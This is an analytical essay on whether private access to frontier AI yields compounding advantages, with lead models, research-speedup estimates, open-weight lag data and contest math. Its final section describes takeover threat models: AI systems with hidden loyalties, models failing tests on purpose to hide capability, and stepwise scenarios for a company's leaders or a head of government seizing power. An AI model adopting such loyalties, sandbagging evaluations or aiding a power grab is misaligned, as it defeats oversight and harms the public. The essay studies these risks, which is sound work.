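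Prediction markets offered a more direct opportunity. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that they gave AI low odds of solving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. For five days, anyone who knew about the proof could have bet on it at those odds, though that doesn't mean anyone did.

These examples concern knowledge about AI itself and don't show that a restricted model makes better trades than a public one. A trading firm that found such an advantage would have good reason to keep it secret, because competitors would copy the method and shrink its profits. The closest thing to a financial result from Glasswing is a defensive one, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. Anthropic reported the case but didn't compare Mythos with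 a public model, and an older model might have detected the same warning signs.

Privileged access may help a company win customers even if its managers make no better decisions. In spring 2026, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicted that schools, hospitals and utilities without access to Mythos might move to cloud services run by a few companies that have it. Those companies could gain customers because outsiders believe they are safer. Testing this prediction would require separating the effect of access from the advantages that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had.

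It is harder still to judge what a private model would add to business strategy or politics, where nobody can check an answer quickly. A computer can confirm that an exploit works or that a proof is valid, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. A company that enters a new market gets one result, perhaps years later, and never learns how the alternative would have gone. The same is true of a party that changes its message before an election. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, a group could be far ahead in those fields and have almost no lead in winning elections. But campaigns also include smaller tasks that can be tested quickly, such as finding which version of a letter brings in more donations, and a better model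 could give one side an advantage in those tasks first.

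## Does an early lead grow or fade?

On the public evidence up to December 2026, early leads in AI have not kept growing. The leading companies keep overtaking each other, and open-weight models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones. That could change, because AI does a growing share of AI research, and a company with a better model may be able to use it to extend its lead.

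### A simple model of a lead

The model below is only an illustration. Let G be a company's lead over its followers, in months of progress at some fixed pace. The lead enlarges itself at a monthly rate α, for example because a better model speeds up the company's research. Followers close it at a monthly rate c, for example by copying. Then

dG/dt = (α − c)G

and the lead compounds only if α exceeds c. With α = 0.10 and c = 0.05, it doubles in about 14 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.05). With the two values reversed, it halves in the same time.

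Some advantages don't depend on the size of the lead. A company with a larger research budget might gain a constant amount, a, every month, whether it is one month ahead or ten. In that case

dG/dt = a − cG

and the lead settles at a/c, where the monthly gain equals what followers win back. If a is 0.2 and c is 0.05, it settles at 4 months. The table shows what happens to a lead of 3 months in each case.

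| Case | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding (α = 0.10, c = 0.05) | 5.5 months | 10.0 months |
| Fading (α = 0.05, c = 0.10) | 1.6 months | 0.9 months |
| Constant gain (a = 0.2, c = 0.05) | 3.5 months | 3.7 months |

Real leads move in jumps, when companies finish new models, and both rates can change, but the equations still help in interpreting the evidence. A company that works twice as fast as it did last year may not be increasing its lead, because its rivals may have sped up too. The lead compounds only if the company is faster than its rivals and its speed advantage grows with the lead.

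### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on α comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it, using benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's capability index alone gives an estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9.

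METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much harder to check than the speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

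Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year:

- In April it said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress.
- In August its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two and that it called a higher figure plausible.
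- In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.
- In November the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI.

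METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The company had a reason to report less, since its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign, but Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it was also preparing to sell shares, which was a reason to report more.

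Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The acceleration was also hard to see early in the year on METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows Claude Opus 4.6, from February, almost exactly on the earlier trend.

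### Why faster coding doesn't mean equally fast progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates how much the increase might raise research output. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, this multiplies their total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. He lowers the estimate to about 2.5 to account for wordy code and code of little value.

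Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

If staff work 2.83 times as fast but have the same amount of computing, research speeds up only 1.77 times. By the same formula, a rival whose model speeds up its staff only half as much as the leader's does can keep pace by using about 2.3 times as much computing as the leader.

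Cotra reasons that if overall progress has doubled, AI must initially have sped up researchers' labour by a factor of four to nine, because labour is only one input to progress. The figure should be higher today, perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

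Cotra's point about easy ideas weakens the case for a compounding lead. The leader has to keep increasing its use of AI just to maintain its new pace. Followers are still working through easier problems and may already know from the leader's results which ones can be solved.

METR's figures allow a crude estimate of α. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 23 months of old-pace progress in a year. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, it added about 0.7 months of progress per month. Dividing 0.7 by 23 gives an α of about 0.03, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives roughly 0.015 to 0.045. At an α of 0.03, a lead would take almost two years to double even if followers closed none of it, and it would shrink if they closed more than 3% of it a month.

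This calculation assumes that AI's contribution grew evenly as the models improved. If most of the gain came after the summer, as Amodei's account suggests, α is already higher. It could also rise sharply if AI took over the parts of research that people still do. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six public models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

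METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

Even that wouldn't show who pulls ahead, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Other developers also use AI, so only the part of the speed-up that they lack adds to Anthropic's lead. Kwa cites a METR survey in which engineers and researchers estimated that AI had roughly doubled their output. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, and links to OpenAI's account of it. Mowshowitz finds METR's result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying.

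### Money, data, staff and rules

A lead can also reinforce itself by bringing in revenue, which pays for the computing to train the next model. That revenue may outlast the lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that customers who have adapted their data, security and staff training to one provider may find it expensive to leave. A company whose model has slipped to second place can therefore keep earning for a while and use the money to catch up. But this helps several companies at once. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can also pay for computing with money from their older businesses, regardless of how their latest models compare with Anthropic's.

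A company with many customers also gains an advantage from usage data. It can see which answers people accept, correct or abandon, and can train on this data if its terms allow. The size of this advantage is hard to judge from outside. It is probably more like the constant gain in the model than like compounding, because a developer learns very little from the ten-millionth correction of a common mistake.

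Researchers tend to want to work where the best models and the most computing power are, which helps leading companies recruit. Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team that was assessing it, but the person declined. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has, so recruitment may now matter less than it did. Staff also leave, and one well-informed engineer who joins a competitor can help it close much of the gap.

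A leading company may also influence the rules its rivals must follow. The White House showed its unpublished testing framework to selected large developers, which gave them time to prepare. Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development could preserve a company's lead or shrink it. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help, and argues that this would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that preserves every company's position would keep the leader ahead, but if the limits apply only to the most advanced models, developers behind the frontier can continue at full speed and catch up.

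### Distillation and other ways to copy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, discards the answers that look wrong and trains its own model on the rest. In the textbook version, the weaker model learns the probability that the stronger one gives to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, which contains less information, but training on it can still save a developer much of the expensive trial and error behind the original model.

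The copier still needs a good model to start from, enough computing power to train it, questions that cover the skills it wants, and access to the stronger model. Public release therefore raises c, because a follower can use distillation to get closer to the best public model but can't directly copy one that only a company's staff can use.

Both leading American developers treat distillation as a threat. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, lists Anthropic's "Distillation defenses" (October 12) and OpenAI's "Combatting adversarial distillation" (November 20). The developers' concern doesn't show how much of their followers' progress comes from copying, and the followers also have good engineers.

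A leak can close a gap much faster, because anyone who obtains a model's file has the whole model at once. But a leak reduces the lead only once, because the original developer still has the staff and methods to build the next model. Whoever obtains the file also needs chips to run it.

Ideas spread more easily than files, and knowing that a method works can save a rival months of failed experiments. Anthropic evidently believes this, since it redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Publication can also help the leader, because it can use its rivals' results.

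### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of how long an advantage over the public lasts, because developers can't withdraw them after release. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, more than a year after that model's release. They nearly matched GPT-4o within seven months of its release. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's combined scale, against GPT-4o's 95.5.

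Epoch AI gives more recent estimates in *Open-weight models* and related pages, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
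| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The lags are longer in the later rows, but those tests cover particular skills, so they don't prove that open models are falling behind. Semafor describes the leading open models as closing the gap in cybersecurity. A lag that stays within a few months for two years looks more like a lead that settles at a/c than one that compounds.

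These lag figures can make open models seem closer than they are. Each lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the lag doesn't show how long open models would take to reach that score.

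Results also depend on who chooses the tests. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3 on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5 came out. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot had an interest in picking favourable tests, but the twelve wins suggest that Fable 5 had already lost its lead for some work.

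As with internal models, a lag of constant length produces a growing gap in capability when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's recent pace, four months of progress amounts to almost 10 points on its index, about twice as much as before.

### Scarce computing

A chip shortage limits everyone, but not equally. It can stop a leader from running all the experiments its AI agents suggest, which lowers α. It can also stop followers from training large models at all, which lowers c.

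American restrictions now particularly affect followers in China. Since November 19, companies have needed a US licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, even if the data centres are outside China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. In the constant-gain model, halving c doubles the size at which the lead settles. If Chinese developers slowed down that much, the present open-weight lag could be a poor guide to the next.

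American companies may fill some of the gap. Lambert calls Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, the best American open-weight model in a while, although Moonshot's larger Kimi K3.1 Pro still scores higher. But an open model doesn't give its users a developer's computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. His figure is offhand, but the difference is large enough to give a company an advantage over the public even when both have the same model.

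### When several companies share the lead

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic's 5-point lead, equal to about four months of progress at the index's average pace of 14 points a year, lasted little more than a week.

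Both companies had been training their models at the same time, and the public scores jumped when each model was ready. OpenAI hadn't done four months of research in a week, so the underlying lead was probably much smaller than 5 points all along.

Which model leads also depends on the task. In the previous round, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, slightly lower than the November brief did. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering, though it came first on the paper's benchmark of 206 tasks, from chip design to trading. Since AI research involves so much coding, the company with the best overall score may not have the model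 that speeds up its research most.

The tie also casts doubt on one reading of METR's estimates of the acceleration, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together. If Anthropic had outpaced the industry by that much for a year, it should have gained about six months of progress at the old pace on everyone else, but its public models show no such lead. Either Anthropic began the year behind or, as METR suggests, its earlier scores were too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was.

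When rivals share a lead, none of them gains much power over the others. If Anthropic raised its prices or refused a customer, that customer could often go to OpenAI. A law firm using one company's model could face an opponent using the other's. Competition also pushes both companies to release their models, which gives followers something to copy.

Rivalry between these companies helps people outside them less. Two firms can compete for customers and still keep their strongest models for staff, or accept the government's choice of early users. The people with access would then, as a group, have an advantage over the public, even if neither company was ahead of the other. An agreement between the companies to limit releases would have the same effect, whether they made it for safety or for profit.

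A company could have a hidden lead even when public models are tied. Anthropic's internal models have been about two months ahead of its public ones on average, and OpenAI's gap may be smaller or larger. If a lead began to compound, it would probably appear first in models that only staff can use. Outsiders would need internal scores from several companies on a common scale to detect it, and METR's assessment covers only one company.

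## Can most people gain from AI while a few gain power over them?

AI can make almost everyone better off and still give a few people more power over the rest, because power depends on how people compare with each other. An absolute gain makes someone better off regardless of what others have. Better medicine, more accurate storm forecasts and more reliable software are mostly absolute gains. A relative gain improves someone's chance of beating others in an election, a market, a court case or a cyberattack, at their expense.

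Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, makes a similar distinction between height and health. Taller men earn more on average, so parents might pay to add two inches to a child's height, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Someone who becomes healthier gains without harming anyone, and may even protect others from infection. Bostrom thinks intelligence brings both kinds of benefit, since it is worth having for its own sake but also helps people beat competitors to the best positions. AI augmentation does too, since a lawyer can use the same model to explain a client's rights more clearly and to defeat the other side.

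Relative gains may not last. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, warns of an "enhanced rat race" in which each generation of enhanced people loses out to the next, which has better enhancements. AI users are better placed because they can switch to a new model the day it comes out, if the developer gives them access.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026) produced both kinds of gain at once. Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, and haggled without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

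In the version that counted, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The gains were mostly absolute, since people swapped things they didn't want for things they did.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus also gained at the expense of people with Haiku. Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, while the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. But participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

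This was a small, friendly market, and the gap between Anthropic's best and smallest models was probably much wider than the usual gap between its internal and public models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller effect in simulated consumer markets, where buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers in negotiations between two strong models. That hardly matters for one purchase, but it adds up to a lot of money for a seller with millions of customers.

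Ordinary people could gain ground on the companies that dominate them today, even if those companies had better AI agents. Consumers already face companies with pricing software and teams of negotiators, so a weak agent may still be better than none. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that widely available agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and claim public benefits for people who struggle with the forms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could also greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

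### How unequal AI changes the odds

In a simple model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. Suppose that one insider faces *n* outsiders who pool their efforts, and that AI multiplies the insider's effort by *a* and each outsider's by *b*. Then

insider's chance of winning = a / (a + nb)

Two equal rivals each start with a 50% chance of winning. If AI multiplies the insider's effort by 10 and the outsider's by 2, the insider's chance rises to 10 in 12, or 83%. The outsider is twice as capable as before, but their chance has fallen to 17%. If AI had multiplied both sides' efforts by 10, their chances would still be equal.

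A large group of outsiders can outweigh an insider's better AI. Against 100 united outsiders, the insider starts with about a 1% chance, and the same multipliers raise it to just under 5%. The insider would need a multiplier of 200 to reach 50%. As the table shows, this protects the outsiders only if they act together.

| Who the insider faces | Insider's chance without AI | Insider's chance with AI |
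|---|---|---|
| One equal rival | 50% | 83% |
| 100 outsiders who work together | 1% | 5% |
| 100 outsiders, of whom only 5 take part | 17% | 50% |
| 100 outsiders who each defend themselves, when the insider has to beat only one | 63% | 99% |

The last row resembles the situation of a hacker who wants to get into any one of 100 hospitals and divides the effort equally among them. The hacker has less than a 5% chance against each hospital, but if the results are independent, the chance of failing at all 100 is under 1%. The hospitals would be much safer if they shared their work, so that a flaw repaired by one was repaired for all.

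Outsiders may fail to unite because each leaves the work to others, or because they want different things. They may also not know they are losing, like the people in Anthropic's market who had the weaker model. AI could make it easier for them to organise. Sharp and colleagues expect that agents could help grassroots groups run campaigns and draft policy proposals, but also that richer groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm a public consultation.

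The multipliers in this model are invented. For most work, the best private model probably gives people much less than five times the advantage of the best public one. The ratio could be higher where safeguards stop the public model from doing the task.

### Can AI agents make up for a lack of people?

An insider with enough AI agents might not need many human allies. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents in parallel to directing a workforce. In the model above, an insider needs a multiplier of 200 to match 100 united outsiders. She would reach it if she could run 20 copies of herself, each ten times as effective as an unaided person.

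AI companies have enough chips to run far more than 20 agents. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch divided the tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the tokens needed to match a person's daily work. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

An insider couldn't easily take over all of that capacity, because OpenAI's customers use the same chips and would notice if their service stopped. Others could also run their own agents. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

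Staff at AI companies already use agents much more heavily than most people do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set no limits on their use of AI tools. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over 21 working days, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $12,600 of AI, almost 15 times as much. The two figures are four months apart, and use was growing fast, so the gap at any one time was probably smaller.

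Using 15 times as much AI doesn't make someone 15 times as effective. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while proposed code changes per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, and people still have to direct them. At OpenAI, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

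For now, AI agents' need for human help limits what an insider can do alone. If agents stopped needing that help, outsiders' greater numbers would protect them much less, and the outcome would depend more on who controlled the chips.

### How many people use AI, and how much?

OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its products alone reached more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses. CTV News reports that the weekly user total covers all of the company's AI products, mainly ChatGPT, and is up from 900 million in late February.

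Few US employees use AI at work every day. The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% did so, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and was between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that AI's benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks. In May, 65% of workers whose employers had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. These are self-reports, which can be badly wrong, as METR's experiment with developers showed.

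In contests, people who don't use AI are worse off than the model's outsiders, who use public AI to double their effective effort. An insider with a multiplier of 10 would beat an otherwise equal person without AI 91% of the time, compared with 83% against an outsider. Getting more people to use public AI would narrow that difference without changing who has access to private AI.

### Do less skilled people gain the most?

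Early studies suggested that AI would reduce inequality between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems customer support agents solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. The later version, with data on 5,172 agents, puts the average gain at 15% and finds that the quality of the best workers' answers fell slightly.

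The likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the best workers' methods to everyone else. That helps beginners, but it may also make the best workers easier to replace. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson warned that employers could come to own such methods. If they do, AI could make workers more equal to each other while giving the employer more power over all of them. The call-centre study measured productivity, so it can't show whether this happened.

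Experiments with an early coding assistant, which suggested code as people typed, had similar results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers and found that those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more from it.

Later evidence is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 developers, in which the least experienced used AI most but only experienced developers became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found gains of 27% for the most junior grade and 42% for senior engineers, but the differences between grades were not statistically significant.

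How much people used AI mattered more at that company. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output of code changes, while light users gained nothing. Everyone could use the tools without limit, so unequal access can't explain the difference. But productive people may have used AI more, in which case AI caused only part of the difference.

One explanation for the mixed results is that early assistants gave beginners answers that experts already knew, while newer agents need someone who can set them good tasks and spot their mistakes. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that even the newer agents helped less active developers more, although less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled.

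Demirer and colleagues also show how much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the coding platform GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. AI tools increased the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. App stores had more new apps, but judging by ratings and download counts, people didn't download more new apps or spend more time on them in total.

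The reason seems to be that people still have to review and release what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done with AI and H is the human effort that follows. Doubling A from 1 to 2 while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%.

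At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many code changes. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became much more common. A company can therefore keep human review from slowing it down by skipping some of it, and an insider in a hurry could do the same.

### Can everyone benefit without having a say?

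AI companies argue that the public eventually benefits from their private models. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief describes the company as built to turn research progress into "broad benefit" through its products. OpenAI also expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for people worldwide.

This is a good answer where the gains are absolute. Once someone sells a drug or publishes a proof, others can use it without access to the model that produced it. AI companies have done this with discoveries made by their unreleased models.

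Releasing a private model later helps less in contests. If a company uses a private model to win a contract and then sells the model to its competitors, they have a fair chance at the next contract but have still lost this one. A candidate who loses an election may have to wait years for another chance. How much a later release helps depends on how soon the next contest comes and whether the winner can change the rules before then.

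Benefiting from AI doesn't give people any control over what the models do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. The company dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks its real mistake was believing the decision was its own to make.

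The episode also shows that outsiders can influence a company without a formal say in its decisions, but only if they find out what it is doing and the company cares how they react. Customers can threaten to leave for a competitor, though this matters more when they spend millions than when they use a free plan. None of this gives outsiders much influence over a model that the company uses only internally.

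People benefit from many things they have no say in. Patients don't vote on which drugs a company develops, and most of them probably accept this because laws limit what the company can do to them. Having no say becomes more serious if the private AI model the company uses to develop drugs can also help it win lawsuits against its critics or lobby for weaker laws. People could then get better medicine from the company while losing their ability to restrain it.

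OpenAI writes that advanced AI must be "democratically governed" and that decisions about automated research should depend on informed democratic choices, so it doesn't claim that benefits are enough. It says that, for now, people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. That counts as augmentation, but those people work for OpenAI.

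## Could a small group use exclusive access to take control?

No evidence published by December 2026 shows that a small group could use existing AI models to seize control of a stable democracy. The serious argument is about future AI that could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A more likely danger is that a leader or company uses better AI to gain power gradually and mostly within the law. This would require fewer helpers than an open coup.

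### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state illegally. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Large secret projects need many people too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

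Forethought thinks AI could weaken this protection in three ways:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could openly answer to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and the people who train the robots might never settle what they should do if he gives an illegal order.
- AI systems could have a hidden loyalty. They would appear to serve the army or agency that bought them while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. One secretly loyal generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next.
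- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that beats the top human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. They could then gain power even if the army and government used no AI at all.

Exclusive access also makes the other two easier to arrange. An executive with the best research model could use it to hide a loyalty well enough that auditors with weaker models would miss it. A president could ask a private AI adviser how to persuade the army to accept systems that obey him.

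Forethought expects fewer companies, and fewer people inside them, to have access to frontier AI. Fewer companies may be able to afford frontier models, one may pull far ahead, or a government may merge the companies into a single project. Inside a company, researchers currently need strong models to do their jobs. If AI took over the research, executives could dismiss the researchers and keep the best model for themselves, citing security. They could also hide how good it was, since a model secretly loyal to them could fail tests on purpose.

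### Gaining power without a coup

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, describes how a company could gather power through internal deployment, using its models to automate research, write code and work as virtual employees. Models may also begin to use other models without supervision. Apollo warns that serious threats could develop this way long before the public or regulators know the models exist.

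To become much more powerful, a company normally has to hire people, launch products or raise money, and outsiders notice. A company whose new workers are copies of a model in a data centre could delay all three. It could sell software or drug designs instead of the model that produced them, and spend the income on lobbying. It could also buy things that everyone will need later, before others recognise their importance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the examples of rare earth minerals, materials for making chips and sites for power stations. By the time a government understood what had happened, it might be too dependent on the company to confront it.

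Some of this would be hard to hide, because data centres need a great deal of electricity and large purchases leave records. But regulators can't work out what a model can do from how much electricity a data centre uses.

Apollo looks to other sectors for lessons on governing technology before anyone sells it. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government to keep anthrax, and a university needs a licence to run a research reactor, even though neither sells a product. These cases support oversight of AI models that a company never releases. The comparison is imperfect because anthrax is always dangerous, whereas the same AI model can write an advertisement or break into a network.

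### A scenario for a company's leaders

This scenario adapts one of Forethought's, in which the head of an AI project puts secretly loyal systems into the army. It assumes AI far better than the public models of December 2026.

| Step | What the leaders need | Who could refuse | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best model for themselves | A plausible security reason and control over who can log in | The board, security staff, researchers who lose access | A delayed release, or nothing |
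| Replace the researchers | AI that can do research without help | Researchers, by striking, resigning or talking to the press | Departures and fewer job advertisements |
| Give new models a hidden loyalty | Control of training and of the records of it | Engineers who still check those records | Normal test results, if the deception works |
| Sell the models to the army | Better products than rivals, and generals willing to use autonomous weapons | Procurement officers, legislators, auditors | Large contracts and new weapons |
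| Seize power | Enough force, and a reason for everyone else to stand aside | Human soldiers, police, operators of power and telephone networks | Almost everything |

The leaders would be hardest to catch while building in the hidden loyalty, because few people would be left to notice it. They would depend most on outsiders when they tried to sell to the army. Buying from several companies would keep any one of them from controlling the whole force, but this protection would fail if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

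The leaders might try to do without the army by having AI design and build weapons in secret. They would need automated factories as well as a highly capable model. A factory needs land, machines, metal and power, so the work would stay secret only if suppliers, neighbours and tax inspectors all failed to notice it.

### A scenario for a head of government

A head of government starts with legal authority, so they can go much further toward taking control before breaking the law than someone without that authority.

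1. She gets a private AI adviser that keeps no records, citing national security. She needs a willing supplier. The company or her own security officials could refuse, and outsiders would see a classified contract at most.
2. She has AI enforce laws that officials never had the time to enforce fully, starting with her opponents' taxes. She needs data and a budget. Legislators could withhold the money, and judges could block the searches. Each case would look legal, but journalists could notice who was being investigated.
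3. She replaces civil servants, including those who run elections, with AI systems that follow her instructions. She needs the legal power to dismiss people and AI good enough to do their work. Officials could sue or refuse to leave, and the dismissals would be public.
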